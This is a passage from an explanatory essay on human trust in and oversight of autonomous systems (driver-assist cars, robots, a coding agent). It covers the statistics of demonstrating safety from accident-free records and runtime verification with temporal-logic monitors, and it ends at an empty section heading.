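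However, it isn't obvious that designers should want trust to recover. Suppose the drone hits a cable because its camera cannot detect thin wires. If an apology restores the supervisor's trust but the camera stays the same, her trust is less well calibrated than before the apology. An explanation that the camera missed a thin wire is more useful, because she can then trust the drone less near wires and as much as before everywhere else. Researchers who measure only how much trust returns cannot distinguish these two outcomes.

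### Complacency

A person who has watched a machine work well for months tends to check it less and may miss a failure, a problem psychologists call complacency.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that tracked where operators looked. Operators who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. Trust in its process or purpose had no such relationship. This fits the idea that a good record in particular leads people to stop checking, although a correlation cannot show which came first.

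Checking less is often reasonable, because every check takes time and most find nothing. But checking less can cancel out the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a drone fails on 4% of drops and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 0.8% of drops fail unnoticed. An update cuts the failure rate to 1%. If she then checks less and catches only 20% of failures, 0.8% of drops still fail unnoticed.

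Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request from Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The agent used to ask for permission before each action by default, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

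The setting may have contributed to the low overall rate, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change that replaced most permission requests with an automated check. The decline during a session is harder to interpret. People who click through requests quickly may also be the people who reach 50 of them, so unless the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous command, some of the decline could reflect which testers remained.

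When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, though, users reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic. They may be rejecting plans over taste rather than safety, but the contrast suggests users pay more attention to occasional, substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones.

### How much the machine does

The amount of work designers give a machine also affects how people cope when it fails. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within each one.

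*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, compares results at different degrees of automation. When the automation worked, people and machines together performed better with more of it, and workload fell, although the workload pattern was weaker. When the automation failed, performance and situation awareness (people's grasp of what was going on around them) were worse with more automation.

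The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. If a program only highlights wires on the supervisor's screen, she still has to look at the garden to choose the take-off path, but she loses that reason to look when the program chooses the path for her. Autonomous systems, as defined here, choose their own actions, so they all fall in the riskier category.

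The meta-analysis concludes that designers can protect either routine performance or people's readiness for failure, but not both. That may be too pessimistic, because a large gain in routine performance could outweigh a slightly worse response to rare failures. The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments by statistical significance, which establishes the direction of the effects better than their size. To weigh the gain against the loss, a designer would also need to know how often the system fails and how serious each failure is.

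### Following a robot in an emergency

Trust can also survive a failure that should have weakened it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, first had a robot guide each participant in a non-emergency task, then simulated a fire with artificial smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions during the simulated fire, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly.

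With so few people, a unanimous result doesn't rule out exceptions. At the 95% confidence level, up to about 11% of similar people might refuse to follow the robot, as might up to about 21% of those who had seen it fail. Even at 21%, most people who had seen the robot get its directions wrong would still follow it minutes later.

*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports several explanations from the researchers. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or been polite. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than others do. If the participants were only going along with the experiment, their behaviour reveals little about trust in robots.

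Further trials give some reason to think the robot's behaviour did matter. The only way the researchers found to stop people following it was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants seem to have given less weight to the robot's earlier mistake than to what it was doing in front of them. But none of them had supervised the robot for months or trained for its failures, so the results are a weak guide to how professional operators would behave.

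### Drivers of partly automated cars

Better evidence on prolonged use comes from cars that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. These cars are not fully autonomous, but their drivers, like many supervisors of autonomous systems, must pay attention to a machine even though they rarely have to intervene.

In an early trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ten people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. They were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

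In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. The first two groups became more distracted by things like phones and food over the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on, in both the first and second fortnights (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

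The third group had the newest software, which escalated its reminders to hold the wheel through colours and increasingly urgent tones. The groups also differed in other ways, so the results do not show that better reminders made people worse drivers. The researchers had recruited the third group for its heavy motorway mileage and had stressed the benefits of the automation in its training, where the earlier training had stressed the limits. This training may have raised the drivers' trust before the trial began, but the design cannot separate its effect from those of mileage and software.

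In a second trial, on the effect of attention reminders, fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month, covering a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and IIHS found that about half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

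Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each warning, but they had learned to nudge the wheel before the reminder escalated and then return to what they were doing. They had become well calibrated to the reminder system, so a manufacturer who looked only at the escalated warnings might wrongly conclude that they were paying more attention to the road.

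Cameras that track a driver's eyes come closer to measuring attention, but they have similar gaps. In 2024, two Ford cars in a hands-free mode called BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered beforehand. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists over-reliance among the causes. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look elsewhere most of the time. The camera also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

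Over-reliance was not the only cause, as the Philadelphia driver was also impaired and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The two investigations show specific ways a distracted driver can satisfy an attention monitor, but they cannot show how common such behaviour is. NTSB (2026) has called for performance standards for these monitors.

Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Some cars let drivers make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. In a survey that described unnerving moments on the road, owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This fits the evidence that people stay more alert when they keep part of the task, although drivers may not act as they say they would.

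None of these studies establishes that partial automation causes more crashes overall. It might prevent some crashes through steadier driving and cause others through distraction. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president, David Harkey, compared it to power windows. By July 2026 he sounded more positive. He said these systems can have a safety benefit but still worried about distraction, according to WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026).

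### Experienced users of a coding agent

The driving trials lasted a month, and longer experience might teach people to supervise well instead of making them careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence from records of Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent run with full auto-approval, and they can interrupt it at any time. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

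Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest account of complacency, in which people stop watching. Moving away from step-by-step approval may also reduce safety only slightly, if most people approve requests as carelessly as the paid testers did.

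But users could produce the same figures without becoming more skilled. Suppose people who approve each action interrupt in 1% of turns, people who auto-approve interrupt in 21%, and neither rate changes. If auto-approval grows from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a change of setting could account for the whole increase. Measuring interruption rates for each setting at each level of experience would show how much of the increase the change of setting explains.

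The default setting also makes the rise in auto-approval harder to interpret. Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed it, so Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have switched because they had found the setting they always wanted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

Self-selection may also affect the figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent, or had a bad early failure, would mostly have left before reaching that many sessions. The remaining users may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to separate learning from selection.

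Users' reasons for interrupting the agent only partly support the idea of skilled supervision, because many have little to do with catching a dangerous mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%). Anthropic used its own model to classify these reasons.

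A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), compared experts and novices in the task at hand across about 400,000 sessions. Experts set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices, and succeeded more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. This suggests that people who understand the work can delegate more of it and still recover from problems. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise it used was that the user corrected the agent rather than the reverse. Expertise in a task is also different from experience using agents.

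To judge whether users interrupt an agent at the right moments, researchers need to know how often users stop it when it is wrong and how often they leave it alone when it is right. The overall interruption rate is not enough, because a user who interrupts in 9% of turns might catch every serious error, or might stop sound work and miss the errors. Planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, would measure the first rate. It would be more informative to plant harmless errors in the sessions of experienced users who had agreed to it, while they worked on projects they cared about.

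## What testing and accident-free operation can prove

The drivers and programmers in these studies judged machines mostly from their own experience. A maker or regulator can use the much longer record of a whole fleet. But even a long record with no accidents only sets an upper limit on how often a system fails, and for rare disasters that limit can be too high to be useful.

### The rule of three

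Suppose a drone has made n drops without a failure, and each drop fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who wants a 95% upper bound on p looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

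p ≈ 3/n.

If a drone makes n drops without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 drops without a failure, the bound is 1%, because a drone with a higher failure rate would probably have failed by then. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 drops without a failure.

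### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. Setting that bound equal to the human rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover it.

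A fleet also has to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of passing this test. At the human rate, it would average three deaths over the distance and have a 5% chance of no deaths. At half the human rate, its chance of passing is 22%, and at a tenth, it is 74%. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to reach the same bound.

Showing a modest improvement takes even more driving. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. The fleet's count would typically vary by six or seven at random, so it would still have only a 50% chance of demonstrating its advantage. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the required distance ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

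Measuring the rate of common events takes far fewer miles. Peter Bishop, a software reliability researcher, wrote on a mailing list that, going by the RAND graph, a million miles (100 cars driving 10,000 miles each) would be enough to compare crash rates. Martyn Thomas replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, judged 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board sufficient to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. But a low rate of such collisions is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car that rarely has minor crashes could still handle a rare high-speed conflict badly.

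### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and that neither the software nor the conditions change.

Suppose the drone made its 300 clean drops in only ten gardens, thirty in each. If a garden's layout alone determines whether a drop succeeds, the repeats add no evidence and the engineer has only ten trials. The upper bound then rises from 1% to 26%. Most real cases lie in between, since a taxi that drives the same street every day still meets different traffic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed.

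Software updates limit what a fleet's record can prove about its current release. If a fleet drove 275 million miles without a death under ten successive releases, each for an equal distance, the newest release would have only 27.5 million miles behind it. The upper bound on its death rate, based on those miles alone, would be about 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Discarding earlier miles after every update is too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But the pooled record gives an average across releases, which could easily mask one bad release. An update that doubled a human-level death rate would cause one extra death every 92 million miles on average, so deaths would reveal the mistake far too late.

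An autonomous car's accident-free record is weaker evidence of its safety in places where conditions differ from those it has driven in. Accident-free miles in Phoenix are poor evidence of how safely a car drives in snow, because Phoenix gets almost none. Detectors that flag unfamiliar conditions may help a car respond to them, but they can't replace a record of driving in those conditions.

### The same limit in flight software

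Aircraft engineers had run into this problem by the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered missions of one to ten hours with permitted failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating the strictest target for a ten-hour mission would take 3 billion failure-free missions, or 30 billion hours. Ten thousand computers running continuously would need over 300 years. Even the loosest target, for a one-hour mission, would take one computer about 3,400 years.

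Butler and Finelli also examined two methods that seem to reduce the testing needed. Reliability growth models project how a program will improve as engineers find and fix its faults, but they still require far too much testing. The other method is for separate teams to write versions of the same program, so that one version can still work when another fails. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 runs, and they fail independently, they will fail together once in 100 million. But the failures may not be independent, because separate teams may make mistakes on the same hard cases. An engineer would need about 300 million failure-free runs to confirm the joint rate by testing, as many as if she had tested the pair as a single system.

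Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguished building a highly reliable system from demonstrating that it is highly reliable, and thought the demonstration was more often out of reach. For example, if an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million.

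### Combining prior evidence with experience

Makers already have evidence about a car's safety before they send it out alone, because they will have simulated, reviewed and track-tested it. Bayesian inference can combine that evidence with the driving record, but in its usual form it requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend such a detailed judgement.

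In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited claim, and the method assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examined how to reason from a single expert claim of this sort, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the approach to driverless cars.

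Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and wants to be 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate. In the least favourable case, her 90% sits at exactly a tenth of the human rate, because any lower rate would earn more support from a clean record. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car would keep a clean record longest. If h is the human rate and g is a tenth of it, then after n miles without a death the odds that the car is acceptable are

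(0.9/0.1) × e^((h − g)n).

She needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles. If she had been only 50% sure at the start, she would have needed about 300 million. Most of the reduction in miles therefore comes from what she believed before the car was driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by someone who co-wrote a paper revisiting Kalra and Paddock's problem, accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove for this reason.

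The method protects her from careless assumptions about the rest of the distribution, but not from an unjustified starting figure of 90%. A maker benefits from a high starting figure, so the evidence for it needs at least as much scrutiny as the mileage. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the prior evidence would already have to be very strong for the extreme targets that Butler and Finelli considered.

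### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. This doesn't complete their test, because the cars drove those miles in a few mostly snowless cities over years of software changes, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

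More common outcomes can already be compared with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The human crash rates came from police reports and state mileage estimates, matched by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

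Researchers at IIHS have since made their own comparison and submitted it to a journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started from 1,692 federal reports of incidents involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, the researchers read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each incident. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%).

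The intervals are much wider for particular kinds of crash. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. These data were compatible with either a large benefit or a serious problem. Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times the distance, show nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its human benchmark.

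Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving automated cars in the reports. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they are involved in fewer fatal crashes.

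IIHS analysts are independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied its crash reports and mileage. Other companies publish little or no mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which lets it include every company that files federal reports. However, a company's mix could look reassuring even if its cars crashed far too often.

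### Which human drivers to compare with

The choice of human benchmark can matter more than the statistical error. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues did neither, and their area included Oakland and other places around the bay. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, so the two estimates of its advantage, 90% and about 76%, differ less than the human rates do.

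Waymo's correction assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the results across all its cities would still show a reduction in injury crashes, but of about 74% instead of 82%.

Critics also object that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes this objection in its headline. Teoh and colleagues note that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that crashing less often than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe". In its published answers to common objections, Waymo says that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, and that nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. That answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but less useful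 to a passenger who could ride with a careful friend instead.

A related objection is that the benchmark includes old cars without modern safety equipment. Insurance claims data partly address this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Professional drivers might be a tougher standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there at the time.

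Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, and a crash with fewer people in it is less likely to injure someone. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people in other vehicles, but an empty car still lowers the chance of an injury. Having fewer people in crashes is a real benefit if the number of trips stays the same. If empty taxis add traffic, some or all of that benefit could disappear.

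*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that dividing crashes by miles does not by itself make two groups of drivers comparable, because they may drive in different places and conditions. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they lacked mileage for each kind of road. Waymo's location weighting should help, but the company acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since studies using police reports and insurance claims all find a large one, but they are a good reason not to treat any single percentage as exact.

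### A good average can hide a repeated fault

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates can miss a repeated fault that a regulator needs to know about. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 100 crashes, where human drivers would have had 400. Its cars meet a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, and a software fault makes them drive past it every time. If one in 500 of these errors leads to a crash, the fault causes two of the 100 crashes. Fixing it would take the fleet from 75% fewer crashes than human drivers to only 75.5% fewer, even though the cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus 1,000 times. Real driverless fleets have had repeated faults around school buses and closed lanes.

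Splitting crashes by type helps reveal a fault only if it causes enough crashes and falls neatly into one category. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in crashes involving automated cars, therefore recommends that safety oversight move from counting events towards monitoring particular scenarios.

For any one scenario, the number of encounters matters more than the total mileage. If a situation arises once every million miles, Waymo's record contains about 271 examples of it, and handling all of them without failure would show only that the cars fail in that situation less than about 1.1% of the time. Gross faults are easier to find. A car that mishandles a situation half the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five independent encounters. But someone has to recognise those encounters in the car's data and know what it should have done, and an error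 that harms nobody may never produce a crash report.

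## Checking behaviour against a written specification while the system runs

In the earlier example of a fleet that illegally passed 1,000 stopped school buses, an accident record would contain only the two errors that led to a crash. A program in each car that compared the car's actions with a written rule about school buses could report all 1,000 errors, if the car's sensors detected the buses. Engineers call this runtime verification, and they call the program a monitor.

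### From a rule to a verdict

An engineer first chooses the events that the monitor will read. The school bus rule needs only three: a bus extends its stop arm, the bus retracts it, and the car passes the bus. She then writes the specification that after a bus extends its stop arm, the car must not pass that bus until the arm retracts.

Software can turn a rule like this into a monitor automatically. The monitor for this rule has three states, "free", "wait" and "violated". It starts in "free", moves to "wait" when the arm extends, and returns to "free" when the arm retracts. If the car passes the bus while the monitor is in "wait", the monitor moves to "violated" and stays there. The car sends the monitor each event as it happens. The trace "extend, retract, pass" leaves the monitor in "free", while "extend, pass" leaves it in "violated". An engineer can also run the monitor on a recorded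 trip, which is too late to stop the car but may reveal a fault in its software.

The monitor has to track different objects separately. If one school bus extends its stop arm and the car then passes another bus, a monitor that did not distinguish the two buses would raise a false alarm. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that avoids this by splitting the trace into a slice for each object or related group of objects and checking each slice separately.

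PyMOP monitors ordinary Python programs. One of its rules covers programs that check whether they may open a file and then open it, which gives an attacker time to swap the file between the two steps. The events are calls to two Python functions, and the monitor is a state machine much like the one for buses. PyMOP found that a function in mycli, a popular database tool, broke this rule when reading passwords from a file. mycli's developers accepted a fix that opens the file directly and handles any error.

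Shen and colleagues ran PyMOP with 73 specifications on 290,133 tests from 1,463 projects. By the time they published, they had reported 93 bugs. Developers had confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12, about one in five of those they had answered. Automatically generated monitors can find real faults at scale, but violating a specification doesn't always mean that the program is wrong.

### How it differs from model checking and testing

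In model checking, a program explores every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system. It can prove before release that none of them breaks a rule, but it needs a precise model, and the number of states can become unmanageable. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations. A monitor checks only the execution that happens. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it can therefore work on a system whose insides nobody has modelled. It can't prove anything about executions that haven't happened yet.

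Like monitoring, testing covers only some executions, but the tester chooses them. Some testers attach a program called an oracle, which checks whether the system's response to each input is correct. A monitor does much the same job. The main difference is that it checks the system's behaviour in whatever situations arise, including ones no tester thought of, which makes it especially useful in open environments.

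Monitoring and model checking also work well together. A proof about a drone has to make assumptions about its surroundings, such as that the wind stays below 12 metres per second. In stronger wind the proof no longer applies, though the drone may still be safe. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) describe using monitors to detect when such assumptions fail. They have also used monitors to check that robots in a manufacturing competition kept to limits on speed and distance near people.

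### Writing rules about time

Many specifications use linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Pnueli introduced for reasoning about sequences of states. It treats a trace as a series of steps, and each basic statement, such as "the drone is in the no-fly zone", is either true or false at each step. Four operators connect the steps:

- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
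- G p means that p is true now and at every later step ("always").
- p U q means that q is eventually true, and p is true at every step until then.

Engineers combine these with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→). If z stands for being in the no-fly zone, "never enter the no-fly zone" becomes G ¬z. If r stands for a drone requesting a landing slot and g for the control system granting one, "every request is eventually granted" becomes G(r → F g).

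### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

LTL defines whether a rule is true of an infinite trace, but a monitor only has the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: false if no continuation could satisfy the rule, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise.

For the no-fly rule, the verdict is inconclusive while the drone stays outside the zone, because it could still enter later. The verdict becomes permanently false as soon as the drone enters, and it can never become true while the drone keeps flying. For "eventually deliver the parcel", the verdict stays inconclusive until the drone delivers the parcel, however long the delay, and then becomes true.

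Some rules can be either permanently satisfied or permanently violated while the system runs. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program that must not do something before it has been initialised. Similarly, a drone might have a rule that its propellers must not spin until it passes a self-test. The verdict is permanently false if the propellers spin first, and permanently true if the drone passes the test first.

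The rule about landing requests can never get a final verdict. After any finite trace, the system might grant every waiting request and receive no more, which would satisfy the rule, or it might receive a new request and never grant it, which would violate the rule. A rule is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation could still lead to a final verdict, so this rule is never monitorable. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives another example, the rule that a drone arrives at its destination and leaves it infinitely often.

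A deadline solves the problem. If the system must grant each request within ten seconds and a drone still has no slot when that time is up, the verdict becomes false at that moment. Bauer and colleagues extended their method to a timed version of LTL that can express such rules. Choosing the deadline is a safety decision. If the drone can hover for only a minute, a 90-second deadline would detect the failure too late, while a one-second deadline might raise alarms over harmless delays.

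*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a refinement that replaces the verdict "inconclusive" with "presumably true" when a system has not yet broken a rule such as G ¬z ("z never happens"). This is more informative but could mislead a supervisor, because the monitor has no information about what the system will do next. "No violation so far" would be a more accurate label on the supervisor's screen.

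### What the verdicts cost to compute

Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL rule into a state machine with the fewest possible states. The machine gives each final verdict as early as the trace allows. Most of the computation happens once, before the system runs. After that, the monitor looks up its next state for each new event, without storing the whole trace.

Another method rewrites the rule after every observation into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If the next step passes without a delivery, "deliver within three steps" becomes "deliver within two steps". In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) used a computer proof checker to verify that this method agrees with their definition of the three verdicts on finite traces.

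Computing the exact verdict can be slow for complicated rules. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), the task is PSPACE-complete, and all known methods for such problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. An approximate verdict takes only polynomial time to compute, but the method cannot recognise rules that are true or false whatever happens. For example, "the drone eventually lands or it never lands" is true from the start, but the approximate verdict would be inconclusive. For most safety rules this limitation matters little, because an engineer can look for such rules before release.

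### How close the system came to breaking a rule

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies temporal rules to measurements such as distance and speed. A drone that passes a cable at 2.1 metres and one that passes it at 20 metres both satisfy a rule to stay more than 2 metres away, but the first does so by a much smaller margin. Fainekos and Pappas later developed a measure of this margin, called robustness, which shows how far a sequence of measurements is from breaking a rule, or how badly it breaks it (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*).

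The robustness of "distance above 2 m" for a single reading is the distance minus 2 m. The robustness of "always" is the smallest of these values over the period, and that of "eventually" is the largest. Suppose a drone records distances of 5, 4, 2.5 and 3 metres from the nearest cable. The robustness values are 3, 2, 0.5 and 1 metres, so the robustness of "distance always above 2 m" is 0.5 metres. A negative value would mean that the drone had broken the rule.

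The verdict holds as long as the sensor error is smaller than this number. If each reading is accurate to within 0.3 metres, the drone was more than 2 metres away at all four moments. If the error could be 0.7 metres, the drone may have been only 1.8 metres away at the third.

The drone could also break the 2-metre rule between readings without the monitor detecting it. If the last two readings, 2.5 and 3 metres, are one second apart and the drone can move at 2 metres per second, it could have flown towards the cable and back between them, coming as close as (2.5 + 3 − 2)/2, or 1.75 metres. An engineer can take readings more often or raise the limit in the monitor to allow for the gap.

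Rules can also include deadlines. Suppose that whenever the drone comes within 3 metres of a cable, it must slow to below 0.5 metres per second within two seconds:

G(distance < 3 → F[0,2] speed < 0.5).

The drone's readings, including one more second, are as follows.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

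The drone comes within 3 metres at second 2, so it has until second 4 to slow to the limit of 0.5 metres per second. At first its speed is too high and the verdict is inconclusive. At second 4 its speed is 0.4 metres per second, which is 0.1 below the limit, so the rule has a robustness of 0.1. If the speed had still been 0.6, the robustness would have been −0.1 and the drone would have broken the rule.

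Robustness values are harder to compare across different rules. The first rule's 0.5 is in metres and the second rule's 0.1 is in metres per second, so the smaller number does not necessarily mean greater danger. An engineer who wants a single safety margin has to choose a conversion between speed and distance, because the logic does not provide one.

### Getting a verdict in time

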